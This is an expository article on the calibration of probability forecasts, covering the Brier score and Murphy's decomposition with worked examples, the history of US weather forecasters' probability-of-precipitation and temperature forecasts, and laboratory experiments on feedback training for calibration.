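# Calibration of weather forecasters and the effects of feedback training

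## What calibration means and how it is scored

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days given 20%, and so on. Meteorologists also call this reliability. Older psychology papers also use the terms "realism of confidence" and "external validity".

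Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated people. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the research and found forecasters quite well calibrated and most other people quite poorly calibrated, usually because they thought they knew more than they did. It tentatively attributed the forecasters' calibration to experience, since they had been stating probabilities every day for years. The usual explanation now is more specific. *Feedback-labelling synergies in judgmental stock price forecasting* (Goodwin, Önkal-Atay and colleagues, 2003) reports that researchers partly credit the near-perfect calibration of US forecasters to regular, prompt feedback on what the weather did.

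If feedback is what makes weather forecasters well calibrated, other people who get quick, clear outcomes should also learn to judge their own knowledge, and perhaps so should a machine that estimates its own chance of success. Researchers dispute how far either inference holds. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave an early reason for doubt in *Training for calibration*. They trained people directly, and the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Weather forecasters may have learned a general skill or something specific to rain. Telling these apart requires a careful definition of calibration, because a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little.

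### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. A judge who gives a statement a probability of 0.7 has not necessarily made a mistake if the statement turns out to be false. But if the judge gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 turn out to be true, as in an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, the judge's probabilities are poorly calibrated. To draw a calibration curve, a researcher collects many stated probabilities, groups similar ones (such as those from 0.60 to 0.69), calculates how often the event happened in each group, and plots that frequency against the group's average stated probability. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal.

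Drawing a calibration curve requires only the forecasts and the weather that followed, not a "true" probability of rain for a given day. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Dawid doubts that one could ever identify a set of days alike in all relevant respects from which to compute such a probability.

People are overconfident when their stated confidence exceeds the proportion of their judgments that prove correct, and underconfident when it falls short. In a quiz where people choose between two answers and then give their confidence, from 50% to 100%, an overconfident person's points lie below the diagonal. A 10% chance of rain is also 90% confidence in a dry day, so an overconfident rain forecaster's curve is too flat, with rain falling less often than stated at high probabilities and more often than stated at low ones. People tend to look overconfident on hard questions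 and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the hard–easy effect.

The base rate is how often an event happens across all the cases. A judge who knows only the base rate can be perfectly calibrated. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, repeat the example of a doctor who gives every unborn baby a 50% chance of being a boy. About half are boys, so the doctor's calibration is excellent, but parents learn nothing from the estimate. The doctor lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

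### The Brier score

Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, introduced a score that covers both qualities in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted to stop forecasters from issuing whatever forecast would score best instead of the one they believed. In its modern form for yes/no events, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

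Squaring the difference is what makes honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* and states *f*. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70% and states 70% expects a score of 0.21. Rounding up to 100% in order to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.30.

Brier added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern one. In the paper's example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19 on that scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, the best score possible with the same forecast on every occasion.

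In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formula along with a much shorter proof:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Group the forecasts by the probability stated. For each group *k*, let pₖ be that probability, wₖ the group's share of all forecasts and fₖ the frequency of the event within the group. Let *b* be the base rate. Then:

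- uncertainty = b(1 − b)
- reliability = the sum over groups of wₖ(fₖ − pₖ)²
- resolution = the sum over groups of wₖ(fₖ − b)²

Uncertainty depends only on the weather. Reliability measures how far the calibration curve is from the diagonal, so a small value is good despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination and increases as the groups' rain frequencies move further from the base rate.

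Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 20 days and a 10% chance on another 80. It rains on 14 of the 20 days and on 12 of the 80.

| Stated chance | Days | Days with rain | Frequency | Contribution to reliability | Contribution to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.80)² = 0.0020 | 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.26)² = 0.0387 |
| 10% | 80 | 12 | 15% | 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.10)² = 0.0020 | 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.26)² = 0.0097 |
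| All | 100 | 26 | 26% | 0.0040 | 0.0484 |

The base rate is 0.26, so uncertainty is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924. The Brier score is therefore 0.1924 + 0.0040 − 0.0484 = 0.148. Averaging the hundred squared errors directly gives the same figure.

This forecaster is mildly overconfident at both ends of the scale. If a 10% chance of rain counts as 90% confidence in a dry day, average confidence is 88%, but the outcome the forecaster rated more likely happened on 82 days out of 100. The average stated chance of rain, 24%, is slightly below the base rate, so overconfidence is different from a general tendency to overstate the chance of rain.

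### Why calibration alone is not skill

A second forecaster, who says 26% on each of the same 100 days, has a reliability term of zero, which is perfect calibration, but also zero resolution, and a Brier score of 0.1924. A third forecaster sorts the days exactly as the original one did but says 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 10%. This forecaster is grossly overconfident, with a reliability term of 0.036, nine times the original, but still scores 0.18, so the perfectly calibrated forecaster has the worst score of the three.

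Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that expertise should be tested by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. Their example is weather that alternates daily between rain and sun. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated and scores 0.25. Another who spots the pattern and says 75% on wet days and 25% on dry days gets a better score, 0.0625, despite being miscalibrated.

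Reliability is also easier to repair than resolution. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction after the fact can always fix reliability in principle, but can never improve resolution. In the worked example, anyone with the records could recalibrate the forecasts by replacing 80% with 70% and 10% with 15%, which would lower the score from 0.148 to 0.144. Siegert shows that Murphy's terms are differences between such scores. Reliability is how much recalibration lowers the score (0.148 − 0.144), and resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast of the base rate (0.1924 − 0.144). Recalibration could not identify which six of the twenty "80%" days stayed dry, because that requires meteorological knowledge.

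Calibration matters to people who act on a stated probability. Lichtenstein and colleagues imagine a doctor choosing between two treatments, one of which is better if the patient has at least a 40% chance of having a condition. If the doctor estimates 45% when past cases support 35%, the patient gets the wrong treatment. A miscalibrated forecast can cause the same kind of error for anyone who acts at a fixed threshold, such as a builder deciding whether to pour concrete.

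Even the combined score is hard to compare between places, because the uncertainty term differs. Where it rains on 2% of days, always forecasting 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0196, which is far better than the score of the forecaster in the worked example but takes no skill. Forecasters can also look more skilled than they are when they are compared with the overall base rate. Suppose it rains on half of winter days and a tenth of summer days, and the seasons are equally long. Someone who uses only the calendar, forecasting 50% every winter day and 10% every summer day, gets a resolution of 0.04. Siegert therefore recommends comparing forecasts with the best easily available alternative, one that takes account of season or of yesterday's weather, rather than with the overall base rate.

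Quizzes complicate comparisons between forecasters and laboratory subjects. When people pick an answer and then rate their confidence in it, the "event" is that their answer is correct, so the base rate is the proportion of questions they got right. As Lichtenstein and colleagues observe, the uncertainty term then reflects how much people know about the topic. Forecasters, however, have no influence over the uncertainty term for rain.

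A good overall curve can also hide large errors in particular circumstances. Dawid proposes a stricter test, in which the average stated probability must also match the observed frequency on any subset of days chosen using only what the forecaster knew at the time. The person who says 50% in the alternating climate passes on the whole record but fails on the days that follow a dry one. This matters for a judge who moves to a new place or a new kind of case, because the new cases may resemble one part of the old record more than its average.

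### Feedback, and how much of it a judge needs

Stone and Opel use a classification of feedback from Benson and Önkal's *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. Outcome feedback is information about what happened after each judgment, such as whether it rained. Performance feedback is a summary of the forecaster's own record, such as a calibration curve showing that it rained on 70% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Environmental feedback is information about the task itself, such as which wind direction tends to precede rain at the station. One would expect performance feedback to help mainly with calibration, since forecasters can use it to adjust their probabilities, and environmental feedback to help with discrimination, since they can use it to distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

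Forecasters get outcome feedback, which means they learn whether it rained, but a single outcome tells them little about their calibration. Rain on a day with an 80% forecast is almost as likely if it actually rains on 70% of such days. Goodwin and colleagues add that people tend to read too much into the latest result, which always contains some noise, so it may take a long series of results to distinguish a pattern from chance. Averages filter out the noise but lag behind when conditions change.

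Checking calibration takes a long series of forecasts. If events given an 80% probability happen 80% of the time, the observed frequency over *n* independent forecasts has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 5 percentage points for 64 forecasts. If the events actually happen 70% of the time, the forecaster is off by two of these standard errors. The observed frequency will scatter around 70%, so a test that requires a gap of at least two standard errors will fail to detect this 10-point error about half the time. Detecting a 5-point error by the same standard takes 256 forecasts. The forecaster in the worked example says 80% on one day in five, so 64 such forecasts take 320 days.

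By this measure, the evidence that the forecaster is miscalibrated is weak. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 14 or fewer wet days out of 20 about one time in five. Over these 100 days, chance alone would give such a forecaster an average reliability term of 0.0025, compared with the 0.004 observed. For the same reason, the improvement to 0.144 is probably overstated. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the partition, when computed from a finite archive, overestimates what recalibration could achieve.

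Researchers often make up for the shortage of data by pooling many people's answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues accept that this is often necessary but note that it hides differences between individuals. They also note that if many people answer the same few questions, one or two deceptive ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, can make everyone look miscalibrated.

On the standard Bayesian account, a rational judge holds one consistent set of probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives. Suppose that each day such a judge names a temperature that tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. Each forecast already takes past results into account, so in the judge's view the successive results are like tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds the stated temperature on 80% of days, the judge must attribute this to extraordinary luck and keep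 forecasting in the same way. Dawid proves a general version of this result: a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run, and a calibration curve cannot change that belief. Dawid considers this an embarrassment for the theory of coherence. It means that the simplest model of rational learning does not describe how people improve by studying their own record.

### Yes/no events and ranges for quantities

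Forecasters predict quantities as well as events that either happen or do not. They might, for example, give a 75% chance that today's maximum temperature in Denver will lie between 63 and 67°F. The forecaster usually fixes the probability and chooses the range, and is well calibrated if 75% of such ranges contain the true value. If fewer do, the ranges are too narrow, which shows overconfidence.

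Researchers commonly ask the judge for several values, such as one that the quantity has a 1% chance of falling below and one that it has a 1% chance of exceeding. For a calibrated judge, 2% of true values fall outside those two limits. Lichtenstein and colleagues call the actual percentage the surprise index, and in the studies they reviewed it typically ran from 20% to 50%. They also use the share of true values that fall within the judge's middle 50% range, which should be half. As with rain forecasts, passing these tests does not establish skill, because a forecaster could issue the same wide range every day from climate records and be calibrated without knowing anything specific about tomorrow's weather.

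People answer the two formats differently, even though the formats are logically interchangeable, since one can always turn a question like "what was the population of Canada in 1973?" into "did it exceed 25 million?". In an experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, people who named values to match given probabilities had 34% surprises, while those who gave probabilities for values the experimenters had chosen had 5%.

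## Weather forecasters learn to state reliable probabilities, 1906–1984

Forecasters gave odds and probabilities for the weather long before anyone checked the numbers against what happened. In *The Early History of Probability Forecasts* (1998), Allan Murphy found examples more than 200 years old. Murphy also split the Brier score into parts. Much of the evidence on American forecasters in the 1970s comes from his experiments with Robert Winkler of Indiana University.

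### Early trials

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that forecasters attach a number to every weather prediction to show how confident they were. He tried this on 1,951 of his own predictions. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, 98.5% of the predictions with a weight of 5 ("almost certain to be verified") were correct, as were 93.8% of those with a weight of 4 ("normal probability") and 78.7% of those with a weight of 3 ("doubtful").

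Cooke could clearly tell his safer predictions from his riskier ones, a skill called discrimination. His calibration can't be assessed, because his weights were not probabilities. His "doubtful" predictions came true nearly four times in five, so anyone who took the word to mean an even chance would have been far off. Decades later, Stallard complained in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* that some forecasters wrote "chance" of rain when they meant 50% and others when they meant less than 20%. The Weather Bureau office at Roswell, New Mexico, had avoided this ambiguity as early as 1920 by issuing numerical probabilities for the Pecos Valley.

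The first sizeable calibration curve came from Salt Lake City. During the winter of 1949–50, eight Weather Bureau forecasters gave each twelve-hour rain forecast one of six probabilities: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. In 1951, Williams published the results for 1,095 forecasts. Through most of the range, it rained less often than the forecasters had said it would, which shows a general overstatement of rain rather than overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were hedging, because people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella for nothing.

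Sanders collected many more forecasts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His 1958 report covers 12,635 predictions of rain, wind, gusts, temperature, cloud, visibility, thunderstorms and several other events, each given as a probability on an eleven-point scale from 0 to 1. They were better calibrated than the Salt Lake City forecasts, even though forecasters did not usually state probabilities for many of these events.

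In 1962, Root published 4,138 rain forecasts from four winters in San Francisco. The forecasters were overconfident both when they expected rain and when they expected a dry day. Root still judged the probabilities economically useful for up to two days ahead.

These studies are hard to compare, so they don't clearly show gradual improvement. The forecasters worked in different climates and predicted different events, and those in Salt Lake City had a coarse probability scale. A forecaster there who thought the chance of rain was 10% had to say either 0 or 20%.

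### What a chance of rain refers to

American forecasters became the standard example of good calibration through one kind of forecast, the probability of precipitation (PoP). A PoP is the chance that measurable precipitation (at least 0.01 inches) will fall at a point in the forecast area during a given period, typically twelve hours. Officially, it is the average chance over all points in the area, but forecasters generally assume that the chance is the same everywhere in the area, and the weather service checks the forecast at one official rain gauge.

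Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, distinguish this from two other quantities:

- Expected coverage is the share of the area that the forecaster expects to get wet. It always equals the average point probability.
- Area probability is the chance of rain somewhere in the area. It can never be lower than the chance of rain at any single point.

Suppose a forecaster is certain that scattered showers will wet 30% of a city but has no idea which parts. The PoP and the expected coverage are both 30%, and the area probability is 100%. If instead there is a 30% chance that a band of rain will soak the whole city, all three are 30%.

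When Murphy and Winkler sent a questionnaire to almost 700 forecasters, only 40.1% preferred the official definition, while 35.6% preferred an area probability and 14.5% preferred expected coverage. The answers also indicated that forecasters sometimes used other definitions when preparing real forecasts.

The definition of rain can determine whether a forecasting record looks calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a year of forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, of which 3,174 covered six hours and 2,936 covered twelve. It was unclear whether the forecasters meant to count a trace of rain, less than 0.01 inches, so the analysts scored the forecasts both ways. With traces counted, the twelve-hour probabilities were too low and the six-hour probabilities were very well calibrated. Without traces, the six-hour probabilities were too high and the twelve-hour probabilities were very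 well calibrated.

An experiment in St. Louis tested whether forecasters could handle the different definitions. Between November 1972 and March 1973, fourteen forecasters produced 771 sets of forecasts. Each set included the chance of rain at each of five gauges (the point probabilities) and the chance of rain at one or more of twenty gauges around the city (the area probability). The definitions appeared on every response sheet. The point probabilities were quite reliable, but the area probabilities were much too low on average. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, found that in 685 sets the area probability equalled the highest of the five point probabilities. In another 59 it was lower, which is logically impossible.

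These forecasters had years of practice with PoPs, but their skill apparently did not extend to a slightly different question about the same rain on the same day. Alternatively, some of those in St. Louis may have seen no difference between the two questions, since over a third of the forecasters in the survey preferred to think of a PoP as an area probability.

### From Hartford to a national programme

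The weather service of the Travelers insurance company began issuing probability-of-precipitation forecasts in Hartford in 1955. The Weather Bureau, later renamed the National Weather Service, followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957, and began issuing them nationwide in 1965.

Just before that, the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office ran a trial from February 1963 to January 1965. Four times a day, the forecaster on duty gave a probability of rain for each period ahead, mostly in steps of 10 percentage points. Only measurable precipitation at the international airport counted as rain. Stallard published the counts for several lead times, measured from the time of the weather map, and printed a full breakdown for three of them. The table gives the shortest and longest of those three.

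| Stated chance | Forecasts, 12–24 hours ahead | Rain followed | Forecasts, 36–48 hours ahead | Rain followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 18 | 89% | 0 | – |
| 90% | 41 | 83% | 1 | 0% |
| 80% | 35 | 80% | 2 | 100% |
| 70% | 32 | 69% | 10 | 70% |
| 60% | 61 | 61% | 27 | 52% |
| 50% | 23 | 52% | 16 | 31% |
| 40% | 49 | 37% | 30 | 33% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 33% | 46 | 34% |
| 20% | 157 | 19% | 123.5 | 21% |
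| 10% | 197.5 | 10% | 190.5 | 16% |
| Under 10% | 781 | 3% | 285 | 7% |

(The half-forecasts arise because Stallard divided forecasts of 15% and 25% equally between the neighbouring rows.)

For the shorter lead time, the reliability term in Murphy's formula is below 0.001, which is no more than chance would produce with this many forecasts if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated. For the longer lead time, the term is about 0.004. Most of the numbers at the top of that column rest on very few forecasts. At the bottom, it rained 16% of the time when the forecasters said 10%, and that error is probably not due to chance.

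Resolution fell much more, from 0.058 to 0.018. By the second day the forecasters had lost most of their ability to tell wet periods from dry ones. They seem to have known this, since they gave a chance of 70% or more in 9% of the short-range forecasts but only 2% of the long-range ones. Forecasters who lose this much information can stay fairly calibrated only if they know roughly how much they have lost. Stallard concluded that forecasters could use steps of 10 percentage points for up to 36 hours ahead, and recommended steps of 20 points across most of the scale after that.

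Lichtenstein and colleagues plot a much larger national sample, a quarter of the forecasts that Weather Bureau offices made between April 1967 and March 1968. Each curve is based on more than 16,800 forecasts. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points for the first period after the forecast and 5 points for the third. The forecasters again used high probabilities less often for the third period.

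Murphy told Lichtenstein and colleagues in 1976 that these data represented forecasters' current performance better than the earlier studies did. He said the results had improved because forecasters had gained experience with probabilities and because these forecasts were made on the job, whereas some of the earlier data came from experiments or concerned events for which forecasters did not normally give probabilities.

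The evidence for the first reason, inexperience, is mixed. The Philadelphia forecasters were already well calibrated before the national programme began, but they could have learned a good deal in two years. Stallard's tables combine both years, so they do not show whether calibration improved. In an experiment with computer guidance in Great Falls and Seattle in the early 1970s, the probabilities in 7,188 forecasts were too high, much as they had been in Salt Lake City two decades earlier. The national programme had been running for several years by then, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation, and Murphy's second reason fits that case better.

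### Putting probabilities on temperatures

Forecasters had no official practice in stating how sure they were about temperature, because the public still received either a single figure for tomorrow's high or a range with no probability. Between 1972 and 1975, Murphy and Winkler asked nine forecasters, four in Denver and five in Milwaukee, to state probabilities for temperature whenever they were on public forecasting duty. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports that the Denver forecasters had been forecasting for 18 to 31 years and stating probabilities for four to eight years.

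Each forecaster began by naming a median, a temperature that the actual high or low was equally likely to fall above or below. Five of the nine then chose ranges to fit fixed probabilities. On each side of the median, they divided the possible temperatures into two equally likely parts, then divided the outer part the same way. These divisions gave a 50% range and a 75% range. The other four forecasters centred fixed ranges of 5°F and 9°F on the median and stated the probability that the temperature would fall inside each.

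Murphy and Winkler (1975), in *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, give the results for both cities.

| Type of range | City | Forecasts | Average stated probability | Temperature inside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster chooses width | Denver | 132 | 50% | 45% |
| | | | 75% | 73% |
| | Milwaukee | 432 | 50% | 54% |
| | | | 75% | 79% |
| Fixed at 5°F | Denver | 122 | 60% | 46% |
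| Fixed at 9°F | Denver | 122 | 80% | 66% |
| Fixed at 5°F | Milwaukee | 267 | 47% | 40% |
| Fixed at 9°F | Milwaukee | 267 | 72% | 66% |

The forecasters who chose the widths of their own ranges were very well calibrated without relying on wide ranges. In Denver, their 50% ranges averaged 6.2°F, while ranges based on the previous five years' temperatures for the same month averaged 14.8°F and were slightly less well calibrated.

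The forecasters who used fixed-width intervals were overconfident in both cities. In Denver, their stated probabilities exceeded the observed frequencies by 14 points for both widths. This is about three standard errors for 122 independent forecasts, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Their probabilities were more informative than those based on past temperatures, but less well calibrated. Murphy and Winkler suspected that some of the forecasters' apparent precision was spurious.

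This is the opposite of what Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards found in the laboratory, where the people who named values were more overconfident. The contrast is weak evidence about the methods, because no forecaster tried both and only two in each city used fixed widths. The difference may lie in the people. Both Denver forecasters who used fixed widths gave probabilities that were too high.

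Murphy and Winkler also looked for signs of learning by splitting each forecaster's record into an earlier and a later half, but they found no large, systematic difference. Longer experience did not help either. The forecaster who did somewhat better than the rest was the youngest of the nine and had been forecasting for only 18 months.

These results do not rule out learning from experience. Each forecaster's record covered only 30 to 57 duty sessions, so each half of the record was small, and the forecasters had already been stating rain probabilities for an average of more than five years. If most of the improvement comes in the first year, as it might when forecasters can check several forecasts each working day, even the youngest forecaster had already made it. The results do give some idea of how much experience with rain helped on a new task. Five forecasters were well calibrated with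 little or no practice, and four were not.

### How forecasters became the standard example

Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) brings the precipitation and temperature results together for statisticians. It draws on both the routine forecasts and the experiments, and concludes that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. Their longer review, *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), covers the subject's history, the methods for scoring forecasts and the relationship to probability forecasting in other fields.

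Forecasters owed much of their reputation to the availability of data. In 1973 Murphy and Winkler believed that meteorology was still the only field in which experts regularly gave the public probabilities. By 1984 meteorologists had evaluated very large sets of forecasts in detail, which the review called unique. Other professionals who dealt with uncertainty every day left no comparable record. Some of them may have been just as well calibrated, so the forecasters' reputation alone does not show that their working conditions were special.

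### Experience, feedback and guidance

Nobody measured the forecasters' calibration before they received feedback, so no study shows that feedback produced it. The earliest results come from Salt Lake City, San Francisco and MIT, and the later ones from offices all over the country, so comparing them means comparing different people. Even the Denver and Milwaukee experiments, which followed the same individuals for months, began after those forecasters had spent years forecasting rain.

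There was no control group either, because every forecaster found out whether it had rained. A proper comparison would need a second group who stated probabilities for just as long without learning the outcomes, and that seems hard to arrange for people who live in the city they forecast for. Forecasters could be compared with laboratory subjects instead, but the two groups differ in much more than feedback. Forecasters have studied meteorology, do the task for a living, and answer questions about one subject. Lichtenstein and colleagues raise this problem for the temperature experiments, where they could not tell whether the forecasters avoided overconfidence because of training, experience, the special instructions or something about temperature itself.

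Forecasters' calibration is also hard to interpret because they consult guidance, the forecasts from numerical or statistical models. By the mid-1970s they routinely received guidance on most of the variables they had to predict, much of it as probabilities. A forecaster who copied a well-calibrated probability would look well calibrated without having judged anything. In *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary April 1973 to March 1978*, Cooley, Zbar and colleagues report that temperature and precipitation forecasts improved gradually over those five years, both at the local offices and at the National Meteorological Center, which supplied guidance to them. The local forecasts may have improved because forecasters were learning or because their guidance was getting better.

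However, copying cannot explain the whole record. Stallard describes the Philadelphia probabilities as subjective, and at the time he expected the cost of computers to limit the use of statistical methods in local studies for years. The temperature experiments are stronger evidence because the guidance gave only single values for highs and lows, with no indication of their uncertainty, so the forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee had to estimate it themselves.

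## Feedback training in the laboratory, 1958–1982

Unlike the forecasters' record, a laboratory experiment can include a measurement before any feedback and a control group that gets none. Psychologists began running such experiments in 1958. Most gave people performance feedback, a summary of their own record, whereas forecasters mainly get outcome feedback. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether people can learn calibration than about how forecasters learned it.

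### The first training experiments

In 1958 the psychologists Adams and Adams asked people whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and how confident they were in each answer. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the confidence scale was defined in terms of calibration. Each person judged 156 pairs a day for five days. After every session, fourteen people saw a tally of their results and their calibration curve, while six others saw only an unscored tally of their answers.

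Adams and Adams measured the average gap between stated confidence and the proportion correct. Between the first day and the fifth, the gap shrank by an average of 48% in the group with feedback, and 13 of its 14 members improved. In the control group it grew by 36%, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement, although with only six controls the 36% may mean little.

Three years later the same authors described a test of whether calibration training transfers from one task to another. On the first day, people judged the percentage of blue dots in an array of blue and red ones. On the second and fourth days they judged whether general statements were true, and on the third they lifted weights blindfolded. On the fifth day everyone did the word task, with 256 pairs. Eight people who had received calibration feedback on the first four days were significantly better calibrated on the fifth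 than eight who had received none.

This is encouraging, because judging word meanings has little in common with judging dots or weights. But nobody practised the word task with feedback, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit of direct training carried over. The training was also unusually varied, with three tasks in four days, which may have kept people from learning a correction that suited only one task.

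An experiment by Clarke in 1960 was less encouraging. Five listeners heard words through noise, chose the word they thought they had heard, and rated their confidence using one of five probability ranges. They had prepared with twelve practice tests of 75 words, scoring themselves and adjusting after each one. Their calibration looked good when averaged over all the words, but when Clarke analysed each word separately, he found that they tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about easy ones.

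In 1962 Oskamp compared two kinds of training. Psychology undergraduates looked at 200 personality-test profiles of men in a veterans' hospital and decided whether each man was a psychiatric or a medical patient. They were right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 78%. Oskamp then split the 28 students into two matched groups and had both judge the same profiles again. One group learned four simple rules for reading the profiles (environmental feedback) and, for part of the session, was told which answers were right. The other group saw its calibration scores and curves after every 50 profiles and discussed with the experimenter how to improve.

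The students who received calibration feedback lowered their confidence from 78% to 74%, while their accuracy stayed at 68%. The gap between their confidence and accuracy, averaged across confidence levels, fell from 15 percentage points to 11. The students who learned the rules kept their confidence at 78% but raised their accuracy from 67% to 73%, and their average gap fell from 17 points to 10. Their calibration improved because they had learned more about patients, so better calibration after training doesn't show that people have become better judges of what they know.

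Few people built on this work. When Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the field in 1976, none of the other authors they covered had cited either the Adamses or Oskamp.

### Training people to give wider ranges

Researchers in business schools tried training people to estimate quantities instead. In an unpublished 1969 study, Alpert and Raiffa asked Harvard students for ranges for ten unknown quantities, gave them a long report on how they had done, and then asked about ten new ones. Schaefer and Borcherding (1973) trained 22 university students over four sessions of 18 questions each. Pickhardt and Wallace (1974) trained one group for five sessions and another for six. Lichtenstein and colleagues compiled these results.

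| Study | Truth inside middle 50% range, before | After | Surprises, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, business students | 33% | 44% | 39% | 23% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, students from other departments | 36% | 43% | 21% | 9% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, direct ranges | 23% | 38% | 39% | 12% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding, imaginary samples | 16% | 48% | 50% | 6% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, five sessions | 39% | 49% | 32% | 20% |
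| Pickhardt and Wallace, six sessions | 30% | 45% | 46% | 24% |
| *Calibrated judge* | *50%* | *50%* | *2%* | *2%* |

Every group improved. The middle ranges contained the true value fairly close to 50% of the time, but surprises, the true values outside a person's 1% and 99% limits, remained at least three times as common as they should have been. Pickhardt and Wallace also found that untrained people had particular difficulty with these extremes. Giving course credit for good performance, or telling people their scores under a scoring rule, did not change the number of surprises.

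The "imaginary samples" method produced the largest gain. Students described a survey result that would leave them about as well informed as they felt, such as "12 out of 20 students prefer Scotch to bourbon", instead of naming the limits of a range. A larger imaginary sample implies a narrower range. The students found this method very difficult and started out worse with it than with direct ranges, so they had more room to improve.

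It's not clear how much any of these people learned about their own knowledge. In their report, Alpert and Raiffa urged the students to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning the outer limits of their ranges. A student who widened every range would have had fewer surprises without knowing any better which answers were shaky.

Two other studies were closer to a forecaster's daily work, because they involved repeated predictions of events that soon happened. Pickhardt and Wallace ran a factory simulation in which 32 graduate students each made 51 assessments over 17 simulated days. The students had 7% surprises for events one day ahead, 24% for two days and 32% for three, and they did not improve as the simulation went on. Pratt asked one expert to predict attendance at two local cinemas for 175 films or double bills over more than a year. The expert learned the outcomes throughout, but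 only 37% of the true figures fell inside the middle 50% ranges, and the only sign of improvement came in the first few days.

If the predictions were independent, the expert's shortfall is more than three standard errors, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. One person is weak evidence about people in general, but the expert made many predictions on a single subject, with clear results, and these conditions are much of the usual explanation for the weather forecasters' skill. The expert's record suggests that they are not always enough.

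### Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's two experiments

In 1976 Lichtenstein and colleagues set out what a good training experiment would need. They worried most about the number of questions. They simulated a person who says 20% when 35% would be right and 80% when 70% would be right. On a 100-question test, such a person could have up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated. A trainer with too few answers might tell people they were underconfident when they were overconfident. They also feared that trainees would improve their calibration by giving less informative answers, for instance by stating the base rate every time. They suggested showing people their resolution as well as their calibration.

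The training experiments that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in 1980 followed much of this plan. In the first, people answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions. For each question, they picked an answer and stated the probability that it was correct. After each session they received feedback on their performance. According to Stone and Opel, this included calibration curves, the Brier score, and separate measures of calibration and overconfidence, and an experimenter spent five to ten minutes discussing it with each person.

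The trainees received performance feedback but no outcome feedback, meaning they were not told the correct answer to any question. A weather forecaster is in nearly the opposite position, finding out whether it rained each day but possibly never seeing a calibration curve.

Calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The second experiment therefore cut the training to three sessions, and the pattern was the same. Discrimination did not improve as calibration did, but performance feedback alone would not be expected to improve it. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training began, so they had little to learn.

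A fairly simple explanation for the speed of the learning is that people only had to change how they turned a feeling of confidence into a number. *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on a later project by the same group for the US Office of Naval Research, lists this as the last of seven steps in answering a question. The earlier steps include searching memory, settling on an answer, and weighing the evidence for and against it. A person who learns that their "90%" answers are right only 75% of the time can correct the last step immediately by saying 75% whenever they have the feeling they used to call 90%. One good look at the calibration curve is enough to make this correction, and ten more looks add little unless they also change an earlier step.

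Noise in the feedback may have contributed. Forty answers at about 80% confidence, a fifth of a session, are enough to reveal a 15-point error but not a 5-point one, so once people had fixed their large errors, they could learn little about the small ones from a single session. Both explanations are tentative, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff called for research into why the training had worked as well as it did.

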